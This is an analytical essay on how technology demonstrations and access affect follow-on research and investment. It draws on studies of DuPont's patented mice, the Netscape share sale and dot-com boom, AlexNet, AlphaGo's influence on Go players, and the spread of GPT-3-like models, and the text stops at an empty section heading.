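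The same economist worked on both studies, and their results don't necessarily conflict. A patent application publishes the sequence, and academics can often ignore the patent without anyone objecting. Celera's customers had to accept a contract that restricted sharing the data before they could see it. Williams also cites surveys of biomedical researchers, which found that trouble getting materials, data or software changes which projects they choose. So the harm in Celera's case may have come more from the difficulty of getting and sharing the data than from ownership of the genes. This is an inference from two studies with different methods, and neither tested it directly.

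### DuPont's mice

A dispute over laboratory mice allows a test in the opposite direction, because restrictions suddenly eased. In the 1980s biologists learned to engineer mice with chosen genetic changes. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two of the techniques, Onco and Cre-lox. Onco inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer or other diseases, and Cre-lox switches genes off in particular tissues. To use mice made with either technique legally, a scientist's institution had to sign a licence that required yearly reports to DuPont on the experiments, limited the sharing of mice between colleagues, and gave DuPont part of the revenue from any resulting product. Making a new mouse from scratch took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents.

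The University of Utah held the patent on a third technique, "knock-out", which deletes genes, but never enforced it. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse supplier, sold knock-out mice to anyone at roughly the cost of producing them.

In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to let academics use Cre-lox and Onco mice under a simple, free licence. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied the effect using 2,171 mice, each first described in its own paper. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite that paper, so citations roughly measure its use. The study compared the change in citations for DuPont's mice with the change for knock-out mice and mice with natural mutations, neither of which the agreements affected.

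Citations to DuPont's mice rose by 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period and 43% after that. It was larger for Cre-lox mice (47%) than for Onco mice (27%), which fits how scientists had been getting them. The Jackson Laboratory had been supplying Onco mice since the early 1990s in defiance of DuPont, but scientists could get Cre-lox mice only from colleagues, who often wanted to be co-authors in return.

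Most of the new work came from people who hadn't used that mouse before. Citations by senior scientists new to a given mouse rose by 38%, compared with a statistically insignificant 13% among those who had already cited it. Citations from institutions new to the mouse rose by 27%, about twice the increase from institutions that had already cited it. The newcomers were mostly academics at other universities, and many may have had long careers in related research.

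Labs also took the work in new directions. Papers citing an engineered mouse usually cover fewer new subjects as the years pass. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) reports that this decline continued for knock-out mice but reversed for DuPont's mice, as labs used DuPont's to study different problems. Cheap access probably matters most to a lab with an unusual idea, which has little reason to pay a large fee for an experiment that may fail. But a new tool can also draw a field toward fewer subjects, as seems to have happened in structural biology after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

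In the published version of their study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found no drop in the creation of new engineered mice after the agreements. This counts against one argument for DuPont's terms, that nobody would make new mice without a chance to profit from them. But the scientists who made the mice were mainly academics, who had other reasons to make them. A company that depends on selling its inventions might react differently.

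The design is fairly convincing about DuPont's mice because scientists cited them at about the same rate as knock-out mice before the agreements, and the timing of the agreements seems to have surprised researchers. But the separate figure for Cre-lox is based on only 28 mice, and the sample included only 102 Onco mice, compared with 1,895 knock-outs.

There were also too few DuPont mice to tell whether mouse research as a whole grew. Based on the study's average citation counts, a 30% increase is about 500 extra citations a year. If all of them had come from scientists who would otherwise have used a knock-out mouse, the knock-outs would have lost only about 1% of their citations, too little to notice. The new subjects suggest that some of the work was additional, but they don't show how much.

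### Access and news

In all three studies, scientists already knew that the technology worked. Journals had described DuPont's mice years before 1998, and by 2001 nobody doubted that a laboratory could sequence a human gene, whether it was one of Celera's or a free one. The difference was whether scientists could get the data or the mice, and on what terms. The AI equivalent is a release, or the conditions attached to one.

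Secrecy orders on patents come closer to a natural experiment on demonstrations, because they keep an invention from most people who could build on it. However, they hide how the invention works as well as the fact that it exists.

Access could have a larger or smaller effect than a demonstration. Someone who can't get the mouse an experiment requires can't do the experiment, whereas someone who never hears of a result may still have the same idea. But access to one mouse helps only the people who want to use it, and news of what it can do may lead others to look for better techniques. Even a laboratory that DuPont's licence kept from using Cre-lox could still know that scientists could switch off a gene in a single tissue.

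An AI laboratory that announces a new model but restricts its use is in a position like DuPont's before 1998. The mouse study suggests that such restrictions would mainly deter academics and small firms with untested ideas. A large rival has more money and more to gain, and could respond by building its own model.

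## The web browser and the Netscape share sale

Anyone with an internet connection could download Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, whereas biologists needed a licence to use DuPont's mice. Programmers at the University of Illinois's National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) released Mosaic in April 1993. Several of them then joined Netscape, which sold shares to the public in August 1995. People learned from Mosaic that they could use the web without technical training, and from the share sale that investors would pay a great deal for a company built on the web.

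### Mosaic

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web at the European physics laboratory CERN, wrote a basic browser in 1990, and researchers in Helsinki and California made others before Mosaic. According to NCSA, Mosaic was easier to get running and was the first published browser to display pictures alongside text automatically. CERN's *First pre-release of the Mosaic browser* records that versions for PCs and Macs came out later in 1993. By December, people were downloading more than 5,000 copies a month.

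The web grew quickly after that. In *Web Growth Summary*, Gray (1996) counted 130 websites in June 1993, 623 that December and 10,022 a year later. But just over a week after Mosaic's release, CERN also made the web's own software free for anyone to use, as MacManus notes in *1993*. The two events were too close together to separate their effects using the website counts.

Total internet traffic didn't grow faster at first. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, put traffic on the internet's main American network, or backbone, at 4.4 terabytes a month at the end of 1992, 8.3 a year later and 16.3 a year after that. It had already been doubling every year before Mosaic. Between June 1993 and March 1995, the web's share of this traffic rose from 0.5% to 24%, while the share of an older file-transfer service fell from 43% to 24%. Some of the web's early growth probably came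 from people switching to a more convenient way of getting the same files.

Mosaic's effect is easier to see in the actions of individuals. Jim Clark, the founder of the computer company Silicon Graphics, had been promoting interactive television, which needed equipment costing $5,000 per set. *Netscape IPO 20-year anniversary* (Lashinsky, 2015) describes how Clark tried Mosaic and then contacted Marc Andreessen, who had helped write it. They first planned an online gaming company, and settled on a browser only after talks with Nintendo had failed and Andreessen's friends in Illinois were about to graduate and could be hired. The venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins invested $5 million in September 1994, after another firm had turned Clark down because he wanted too high a price.

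### What investors learned from Netscape

Netscape released its browser in December 1994 and sold $12 million of software in the second quarter of 1995, but it wasn't yet profitable. Companies traditionally had three profitable quarters before going public. On 9 August Netscape sold its shares at $28. They began trading at $71 and closed at $58.25, according to The 1995 Blog (2020).

Investors were already curious about the internet before the sale. Between 50 and 75 people came to meetings where Netscape would normally have met three or four analysts, and many of them asked about the internet in general. Clark had pushed for the sale partly because Spyglass, another browser company, had filed to go public in May. If Netscape had waited, investors could still have bid for shares in a less famous browser company that summer.

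The high price mattered to venture capitalists because a start-up usually needs several rounds of funding, and an early investor can lose everything if nobody provides the next one. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation* (2011) that investors back more innovative projects when this risk is low. After August 1995, investors had good reason to think the public would buy shares in an internet company before it made a profit.

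### The boom and the crash

Most of the figures below come from Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*

| | Before | At or near the peak | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq share index | about 1,000 (August 1995) | 5,132 (March 2000) | 1,185 (September 2002) |
| Internet start-ups funded by venture capital, per quarter | about 50 (until mid-1998) | 490 (early 2000) | about 50 (mid-2002) |
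| Internet companies going public, per quarter | – | 44 (third quarter of 1999) | 0 (fourth quarter of 2000) |
| Money committed to internet venture funds, per quarter | – | $15.1 billion (late 1999) | $283 million (third quarter of 2001) |

The timing of start-up funding suggests that the Netscape share sale does not explain the whole boom. Nearly three years after the sale, venture capitalists were still funding only about 50 internet start-ups a quarter. The size of their investments had been rising since 1996, but the number of start-ups they funded each quarter rose tenfold only after mid-1998.

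Later news fits that timing better. Online sales at Christmas 1998 beat a widely quoted forecast of $2.3 billion, and the press judged online shops by revenue and customers rather than profit. The Federal Reserve had also cut interest rates three times that autumn, which made borrowing cheaper. A year later online sales doubled or trebled, but few internet companies made a profit, and share prices began to fall in March 2000.

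Opening the network to business was probably necessary for the boom. The US National Science Foundation, which restricted commercial use of its network, stopped running the backbone in April 1995, and private companies took over. Businesses had already started going online before then. In Gray's counts, commercial addresses rose from 1.5% of websites in June 1993 to 18% by the end of 1994 and 50% by January 1996. Computers had been getting cheaper for years, which helps explain why the web had an audience but not why funding jumped in 1998.

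### Start-ups funded in hot markets

If a demonstration attracts a lot of investment, does the money fund anything new? Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004. They divided that period into parts, split the quarters in each part into a busier half and a quieter half, and tracked what had become of the companies by the end of 2010.

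| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first investment | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents within three years of first funding* | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent* | 8.4 | 5.5 |

*Only for companies that later went public.

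The pattern held within individual investors' records, so an influx of inexperienced investors doesn't fully explain it. Experienced investors also made riskier bets in busy quarters, and only their successes were clearly larger. The failure rate was still higher when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf excluded companies first funded in 1998–2000.

Better ideas could have both attracted the money and produced the bigger successes. To check this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money raised by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so venture funds tend to raise more when buyout funds do, whatever the state of new technology. When venture funding rose for this reason, the effects were larger, so better ideas probably weren't the whole explanation. The test would be misleading if the optimism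 that brings money into buyout funds also leads people to start riskier companies.

The averages in the table give a rough estimate of λ, the exponent that links research inputs to speed. First investments came to about three times as much in a busy quarter as in a quiet one, and the companies funded in busy quarters that later went public produced about twice as many patents as their quiet-quarter counterparts. If money were the only difference, λ would be about 0.65. The true value could well be lower, because busy quarters probably also had better ideas to fund. The calculation also doesn't show whether the additional patents would have come a few years later anyway.

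### Whether too many companies entered

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that too few internet companies started before the crash, although many people concluded afterward that there had been far too many. They began with 1,142 funding requests sent to one venture capital firm between 1998 and 2002, and kept the 788 internet companies that had built a website and offered something for sale. By 2004, 48% were still offering their service, either independently or under a new owner.

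About 14% of the internet companies closed in an average year from 2000 on, which is fairly normal for a new industry. The figure for American carmakers was 15% a year in the 1900s and 18% in the 1910s, and for television makers it was 15% in the early 1950s. Companies with venture capital were no more likely to survive than the rest, once the study allowed for their age and type of business.

Goldfarb and colleagues blame a belief that an internet company had to "get big fast" to shut out its rivals. Venture capitalists could see one another making large bets but had to wait years for the results. After enough bets, each investor had reason to follow the others even when its own information suggested otherwise. Entrepreneurs who shared the belief may have stayed out of any market that already had a big company in it, and heavy spending probably raised the price of skilled staff for everyone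 else.

Webvan, an online grocer, spent about $1 billion entering many major cities and then collapsed. Several small grocers trying different methods in different cities could have taught the industry more for the same money. FreshDirect did something like this on its own by refining its system in New York before trying to expand, as strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* describes.

The evidence of waste is stronger than the evidence that too few companies were founded. Of the companies with at least $3 million in funding, 86 had closed or paid out to investors, with a combined return of about minus 45% a year. Another 52 were still private, so the final result may have been better. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that survival is their only evidence for too little entry. But survival rates are weak evidence about companies that nobody founded, and a small website costs much less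 to keep open than a car factory.

### Speeding up the web or spending early

Internet traffic growth sped up sharply, but only for two years. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that American backbone traffic reached about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996, nearly a hundred times its level two years earlier. At the old rate of doubling every year, it would have taken until mid-2001 to reach that level. After 1996, growth returned to about a doubling each year without slowing further, so traffic stayed four to five years ahead of its earlier trend until at least 2000.

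Netscape's browser, the commercial takeover of the backbone and the publicity from the share sale all came just before or during the jump in traffic. Without a traffic estimate for the end of 1995, it's hard to say which came first. The jump may also be somewhat overstated, because the 1994 figure leaves out traffic carried only on other networks. The surge in venture capital can't have caused the jump, since it came two years later, and traffic then grew no faster than it had in the early 1990s. Perhaps doubling a much larger network each year required much more investment, in which case the money helped to maintain the pace.

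Tests on single connections suggest that adding capacity did little by itself to increase traffic. When the British academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998, traffic rose by less than a third in the following days. On the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, capacity grew by 165% a year between 1996 and 2001, but traffic grew by a steady 88% a year, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*.

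Telecommunications companies built far more than that growth required. Investors and many people in the industry believed that traffic was still doubling every three or four months, but it had grown that fast only in 1995 and 1996. The head of the network company Level 3 was still citing this rate in late 2000 as proof that the supply of optical fibre couldn't meet demand. Doubling every three months would have increased traffic almost 17-million-fold in six years.

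Much of the fibre eventually came into use. Odlyzko later reported that traffic was still close to doubling every year after the crash, and at that rate even a network with eight times the capacity it needs fills up in three years. The owners lost money, but later users got cheap capacity. Companies had laid the fibre before it was needed, which did relatively little harm because fibre lasts for decades. The chips that AI companies are buying now lose their value much sooner.

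The software is harder to credit to the boom. The company's most lasting contribution may be JavaScript, the programming language that makes web pages interactive, but a Netscape engineer wrote the first version in May 1995, before the share sale. The boom also drew people into computing work, and many of them presumably kept their skills after the crash. But some of the money only raised the pay of people who already had those skills.

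On this evidence, the boom of 1998 to 2000 mostly moved spending earlier, while the browser and the opening of the network did more to speed up the web's growth. The best argument for the boom is that it funded unusual companies. Matthew Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot markets everything that would have been funded before still gets funded, "plus new, more radical things". In early 1999 the venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google, although Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated web search. An investor at another firm had refused to meet the founders. In a colder market Google might have waited years for that money, or Sequoia might have invested anyway.

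## ImageNet in 2012 and AlphaGo in 2016

The AI boom of the 2010s started with an academic contest, years before AI had a product as popular as Netscape's browser. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 researchers competed every year to write programs to recognise what was in them. The main task had 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. A program made five guesses for each photograph, and it was marked wrong if none was right.

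In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best team. Their program, AlexNet, was a neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers. Neural networks were decades old, but most researchers thought large ones took too long to train. The Toronto group trained theirs in about a week on two graphics chips made for video games.

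The winners published a paper on their method that December and put their code online. Anyone with a good gaming computer could soon try the method.

If the Toronto group hadn't entered, another neural network would probably have won before long. Researchers had been using graphics chips for AI since the late 2000s, and a Swiss group had used them to win a traffic sign recognition contest in 2011. Google and Microsoft were already working on neural networks for speech recognition. But AlexNet surprised most computer vision researchers, and its margin of victory was hard to dispute.

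### Hiring and investment

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) quotes Krizhevsky recalling the weeks after the contest: "We started getting acquisition offers very quickly." Google bought the three winners' company in March 2013. That December, Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer at New York University, and in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory.

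The table shows how much money and how many people went into AI over the following years. The investment and contract figures come from Hernandez and Brown, and the rest come from Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report*.

| | Around 2012 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI start-ups | $7 billion (2012) | $40 billion (2018) |
| AI share offerings, mergers and acquisitions | $5 billion (2012) | $23 billion (2018) |
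| US government contracts for AI | $150 million (2012) | $728 million (2018) |
| New North American AI PhDs taking jobs in industry | 44.4% (2010) | 65.7% (2019) |
| AI's share of US computer-science PhDs | 14.2% (2010) | 23% (2019) |
| AI's share of peer-reviewed papers worldwide | 1.3% (2011) | 3.8% (2019) |

These before-and-after comparisons include whatever growth would have happened anyway. For example, total venture capital investment grew a lot between 2012 and 2018, so AI start-ups would probably have received more money even without AlexNet.

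### Who published more at AI conferences

Ahmed and Wahed tried to estimate what would have happened without the 2012 result. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing, which deep learning (the use of large neural networks) had affected much less.

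Their method uses the 47 non-AI conferences to predict what the AI conferences would have looked like. Suppose a mix of non-AI conferences attracted as many papers from technology firms as one AI conference did in every year up to 2011. If the mix then attracts 30 such papers in 2015 and the AI conference attracts 50, the method attributes the extra 20 to whatever changed in AI. The actual, more elaborate calculation estimates the trends that the non-AI conferences shared and how closely each AI conference had followed them before 2012.

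| Authors' employer | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the prediction |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 |
| Firms outside the Fortune Global 500 | +16.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2* |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1* |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

*Statistically indistinguishable from zero.

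A paper with authors from Google and Stanford counts once for each group, which makes the gains look bigger than they were. Of the firms' extra papers per conference, 41 were joint work with universities and 8 were by firms alone. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the gain fell to 22 papers for large technology firms and 18 for the top 50 universities. By that count, all the lower-ranked groups had fewer papers than predicted.

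The calculation also adjusts for the total number of papers at each conference, so it mainly shows who published there and gives little information about how much the conferences grew. That growth may have been the bigger effect of the 2012 result. The figure of "14 fewer papers" doesn't necessarily mean that those universities published less than before. They may have published more, but with a smaller increase than the growth of the conferences would predict.

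### What the 2012 contest can explain

Ahmed and Wahed ran two checks on their method. They applied it to software engineering conferences, where deep learning shouldn't have made much difference, and found no effect. They also reran it as if the contest had taken place in 2009 and again found no effect. So the method doesn't seem to find effects where there are none, and something did change at AI conferences after 2012.

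It's less clear that the contest caused the change. The estimated effect on large technology firms was small until 2014, became large from 2016, and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019, so roughly half of the extra papers over the eight years came in the last year. By then researchers had also seen AlphaGo and the Transformer, and firms had started making specialised AI chips. The estimate includes the effects of everything that happened to AI but not to the rest of computer science after 2012, and the contest's share of those effects probably shrank each year.

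The non-AI conferences may also have lost authors to AI. If a Google engineer switches from writing papers on databases to writing about neural networks, the prediction for AI conferences is too low and the estimated effect too high. Ahmed and Wahed accept that this may have inflated their later figures. Some authors surely did switch, since Lu and colleagues' 36-year study of computer science found that more authors moved into AI than out of it.

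But with 47 comparison conferences, the error is probably modest. If every extra paper by a large technology firm replaced one at a non-AI conference, and the losses were spread evenly, each of those conferences would lose about 8 papers a year. If this lowered the predictions by the same amount, the true gain would be about 37 papers instead of 44.5. Papers by researchers who switched fields are still extra papers for AI, though not for computer science as a whole.

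A harder problem is that researchers learned three things from AlexNet within about two months: that a neural network could recognise photographs much better than other programs, how to build one, and that cheap graphics chips could train it. No study of 2012 can therefore show how they would have reacted to AlexNet's error rate alone.

The losses at lower-ranked universities suggest that news and a published method weren't enough, since those universities heard about AlexNet when everyone else did and could download the same code. Ahmed and Wahed blame a lack of computing power. They found that firms' presence at AI conferences rose along with the computing power used in the largest AI projects, and that lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods that need less computing power. The first finding is weak evidence, because two things that both grew quickly after 2012 will look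 related whether or not they are. Salaries could also explain the gap, since firms and rich universities could outbid the others for the few people who knew how to train these networks.

Paper counts are also only a rough guide to progress. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) counted almost four new AI papers an hour on a popular preprint server in 2019, 148 times the rate in 1994. AI did not advance 148 times as fast, and part of the increase came from researchers getting used to posting papers online. Hernandez and Brown measured progress more directly, finding that by 2019, training a network to recognise images as well as AlexNet took 44 times less computation than in 2012. Their measurements start with AlexNet, so they can't show whether efficiency improved faster after it than before.

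### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

Go is a board game with so many possible positions that a computer can't search through them all. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Lee had expected to win all five, and many experts had thought such a program was a decade away. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China. Two months later, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

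The common claim that AlphaGo prompted the plan rests mainly on two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI. According to Quartz, they told the *New York Times* that the Go defeats had played a role. The claim got stronger as people repeated it. An article on the website of the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) said that the games had "galvanized the country's politicians", and the Council on Foreign Relations says the match against Lee was China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

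Ke Jie's defeat probably came too late to influence the plan much. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's completion date as 8 July, six weeks after his last game. The plan covered topics from voice recognition to robots for exploring the Arctic, and officials are unlikely to have written it from scratch in six weeks. The government had also said in February, before the match, that it would fund a national deep-learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu.

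Chinese officials were interested in AI before AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in March 2016. In July 2015, China's cabinet listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), the biggest Chinese companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets for it.

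Other governments were also writing AI strategies. Canada published the first national one in 2017, and more than 30 countries and regions had followed by the end of 2020, according to Stanford HAI. Most of them had no tradition of playing Go. China would very likely have published a plan around then even if AlphaGo had lost.

The matches clearly got attention, and they could still have made AI a higher priority or brought the plan forward. The researcher Gabriele de Seta describes how, before the match against Ke Jie, the authorities banned Chinese websites from covering it live, even in text. That would make sense if officials already cared about AI and didn't want the public to watch a Chinese champion lose to an American company's program. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who popularised the comparison with Sputnik, wrote that the excitement "didn't quite rival" the American reaction in 1957.

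Lee also credits the plan with a surge in private investment, because Chinese investors provided 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017. But the plan came out in late July, so investors may have already committed much of that money.

### How Go players learned from AI

Professional Go players provide better evidence on what people can learn from a demonstration. They saw AlphaGo win in March 2016 and could study every move it played, but DeepMind never gave them the program. Then, in February 2017, an update made Leela, a program anyone could download, stronger than any human. Leela Zero, which was open-source, followed in October 2017. Players could now set up any position, see their chance of winning after each possible move, and find out how the program would reply.

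*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by 357 South Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. It used Leela Zero to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning. If the best move would have given a 55% chance and the player's move gave 52%, the gap was 3 percentage points. The average gap hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee, but it shrank clearly after Leela Zero came out, mostly in the first 50 moves of a game.

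South Korea's military draft provided a comparison group. Men have to serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and players on military service had little time or equipment to study with AI and didn't improve. After Leela Zero's release, the gap for players outside the military shrank by 0.28 points more than the gap for those serving. In the months between AlphaGo's win and Leela Zero, the difference was only 0.08 points, but that figure has a margin of error of about 0.26, so the draft comparison can't rule out that AlphaGo's games helped just as much as Leela Zero. The flat average for all players in those months is better evidence that they didn't.

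Another group, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), reached a similar conclusion in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, which examined 749,190 opening moves by 1,241 professionals between 2015 and 2019. Before Leela's update in February 2017, the professionals' moves were on average 2.47 points worse than the best move. Afterwards the gap was about 30% smaller, and players more often chose the same move as the program. An earlier program, Crazy Stone, had no visible effect when it came out in 2015, presumably because it played worse than the professionals.

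This study has no comparison group of players who couldn't use the programs. But younger players, who probably used them more, improved more than older ones. Players in China and South Korea also improved more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower. The two studies disagree about whether play improved in early or late 2017, perhaps because they looked at different players and parts of the game. In both, players got better only after they could use a strong program themselves, at least 11 months after Lee's defeat.

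Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, found that the quality of professional Go play barely changed for 66 years from 1950, then rose sharply. They treat AlphaGo and the later programs as a single event, so their study can't separate the effects of the two. It does show that players weren't only memorising, because moves that differed from the program's choice also improved, as did moves too late in the game for any player to have prepared for the position.

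The programs also made openings less varied, as many players gave up old habits and settled on the same new ones. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the four most common standard corner sequences made up about 8 to 13% of those played in a year before 2017, and as much as 37% afterwards. One sequence that was almost never played before rose to 18.7%.

Professional Go players who watched AlphaGo win couldn't build a copy, but an AI laboratory or a programmer might. DeepMind had described its method in a paper in January 2016, two months before the match, and Gian-Carlo Pascutto, the developer of the Go program Leela, used a similar method for the 2017 update. He wanted to understand how deep learning worked and had no interest in playing Go. In October 2017 DeepMind published a second paper, on a stronger version called AlphaGo Zero, and the first version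 of Leela Zero came out about a week later. Volunteers then lent their computers to train it.

DeepMind published AlphaGo's method, so keeping the program to itself seems to have delayed players' access to such a program by only about a year. Without the papers, the delay would probably have been longer, because programmers would have known that a computer could beat the best players but would have had to work out how.

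## GPT-3 and the laboratories that followed it

In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word). Like DeepMind with AlphaGo, it published the method but held back the best version. At first it released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The largest had 1.5 billion, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI released the larger versions in May, August and November, after looking for signs of misuse and finding very few.

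### Copies of GPT-2

Other people built similar models before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, and Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* describes several of these efforts. In May researchers in Seattle announced Grover, a model for generating fake news articles, after about two months' work. They held back the largest version at first but published their training code, which OpenAI hadn't done. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 in about 200 hours, on computers that Google let him use for free. In August two graduate students at Brown University put a full-size copy online, three months before OpenAI released the original.

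Leahy said the code OpenAI had released was "basically 80% of what you need". The computing time would have cost $25,000 to $50,000, which many companies and universities could afford. He also said that OpenAI's secrecy had made GPT-2 more tempting to copy. He planned to publish his version until an AI safety researcher persuaded him that OpenAI's caution might set a good precedent. His copy turned out to be much worse than the original.

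### What GPT-3 showed

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. The design was nearly the same; OpenAI had mainly made the network bigger and trained it longer on more text.

Most language programs at the time needed further training on thousands of examples before they could do a new task. GPT-3 could often do one with only an instruction or a few examples typed in front of the question. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it on more than two dozen sets of tasks. On one reading comprehension test, GPT-3 scored 85, up from GPT-2's 55. On a trivia test, GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions correctly, matching or beating models that were trained for the test and also couldn't look anything up. It still did badly on some reading tests and at judging whether one sentence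 follows from another.

OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, and performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. This mattered to other laboratories because it suggested that an even bigger model would be better still. It also meant that the demonstration revealed much of the method, which was to repeat OpenAI's earlier work on a much larger scale.

The GPT-3 paper listed the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings for all eight versions of the model. OpenAI kept private the trained model, the training code and the software that spread the work over many chips. From June 2020, it let selected users use GPT-3 through a programming interface without having a copy of the model.

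### When people noticed

OpenAI had tried not to attract attention to GPT-3. One employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper for months, partly out of concern about speeding up work on artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human). The employee called it "a really big, dull paper". OpenAI also didn't write its usual blog post.

The public mostly ignored the paper. Google searches for "GPT-3" stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July, then reached it in the week of 19 July. Posts on Twitter rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. The most popular came from early users who showed GPT-3 writing working software.

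The surge therefore came more than six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the method, when access to the model let outsiders make their own demonstrations. But its timing is a poor guide to when rival laboratories reacted, because their researchers could read the paper in May and some may have heard about GPT-3 earlier.

### Cottier's case studies

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier of the research organisation Rethink Priorities studied how other developers came to have models like GPT-3. He counted a model as similar if it predicted text, used its whole network for every word, had enough training data for its size, and took at least 10²³ calculations to train, about a third as many as GPT-3.

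He started from a database of AI systems, added models that experts told him about, and checked a list of Chinese models. By September 2022 he had found 13 that qualified. He chose nine models to study in detail, and included two that had fallen short because failures could show what had held developers back.

Cottier also questioned people who had worked on large language models, including Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind, former Google employee Iulia Turc, and Sid Black of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that Leahy had co-founded. Another, who worked at an AI safety laboratory, stayed anonymous.

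| Model | Developer | Parameters | Published | Who could get the weights in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | May 2020 | Nobody outside |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 | Nobody outside |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | February 2022 | Anyone |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 | Nobody outside |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 | Researchers, on request |

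The biggest obstacle was computing power. Every developer that succeeded had roughly $1 million to $10 million to spend on it, and Cottier estimated that it made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries (90% confidence interval: 64% to 98%). The second biggest obstacle was finding engineers who could keep hundreds of chips working together. With one possible exception, every successful developer had a team of ten or more people.

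He thought publicity about GPT-3's abilities had helped followers most, then free computing power from sponsors, then free software for training large models. This ranking is his judgement, not a measurement. He was also very uncertain whether the publicity had strongly influenced any particular leading laboratory.

### Eleven months early

To judge what GPT-3 changed, Cottier first asked when experts would have expected a model like it. His answer was April 2021, 11 months after the real one, with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. It's a weighted average of three guesses:

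| Basis for the guess | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in the computing power used to train AI models | 25 | 30% |
| The same growth, but for unusually large models | 2 | 50% |
| A remark by the anonymous researcher | 12 | 20% |

The sum is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months.

The first guess is an average of five extrapolations, which range from 9 to 75 months depending on which models they include. For the second, he judged from a chart that big projects often used about ten times as much computing power as the trend, then found the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's total. He considered this estimate closest to what he wanted to know, but by that estimate alone, GPT-3 was only two months early.

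The confidence interval is also too narrow. Two of the three guesses behind it, 2 and 25 months, fall outside it. Averaging the guesses shrank the margin from about 10 months each to about 6, which assumes that their errors are independent. The first two guesses use the same data, and Cottier acknowledges that the interval should probably be wider for this reason. The 10-month margin is also just one standard deviation of four of his extrapolations, which would normally cover about two-thirds of cases, not 90%.

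The trend in model size gives another estimate. Brown and colleagues list earlier models of this kind, which grew from 100 million parameters in mid-2018 to 17 billion in February 2020. At that pace, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared around November 2020, six months after GPT-3 did. This estimate is no more reliable than the others, since it uses only the first and last models on the list, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of trend.

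### How much GPT-3 sped up its rivals

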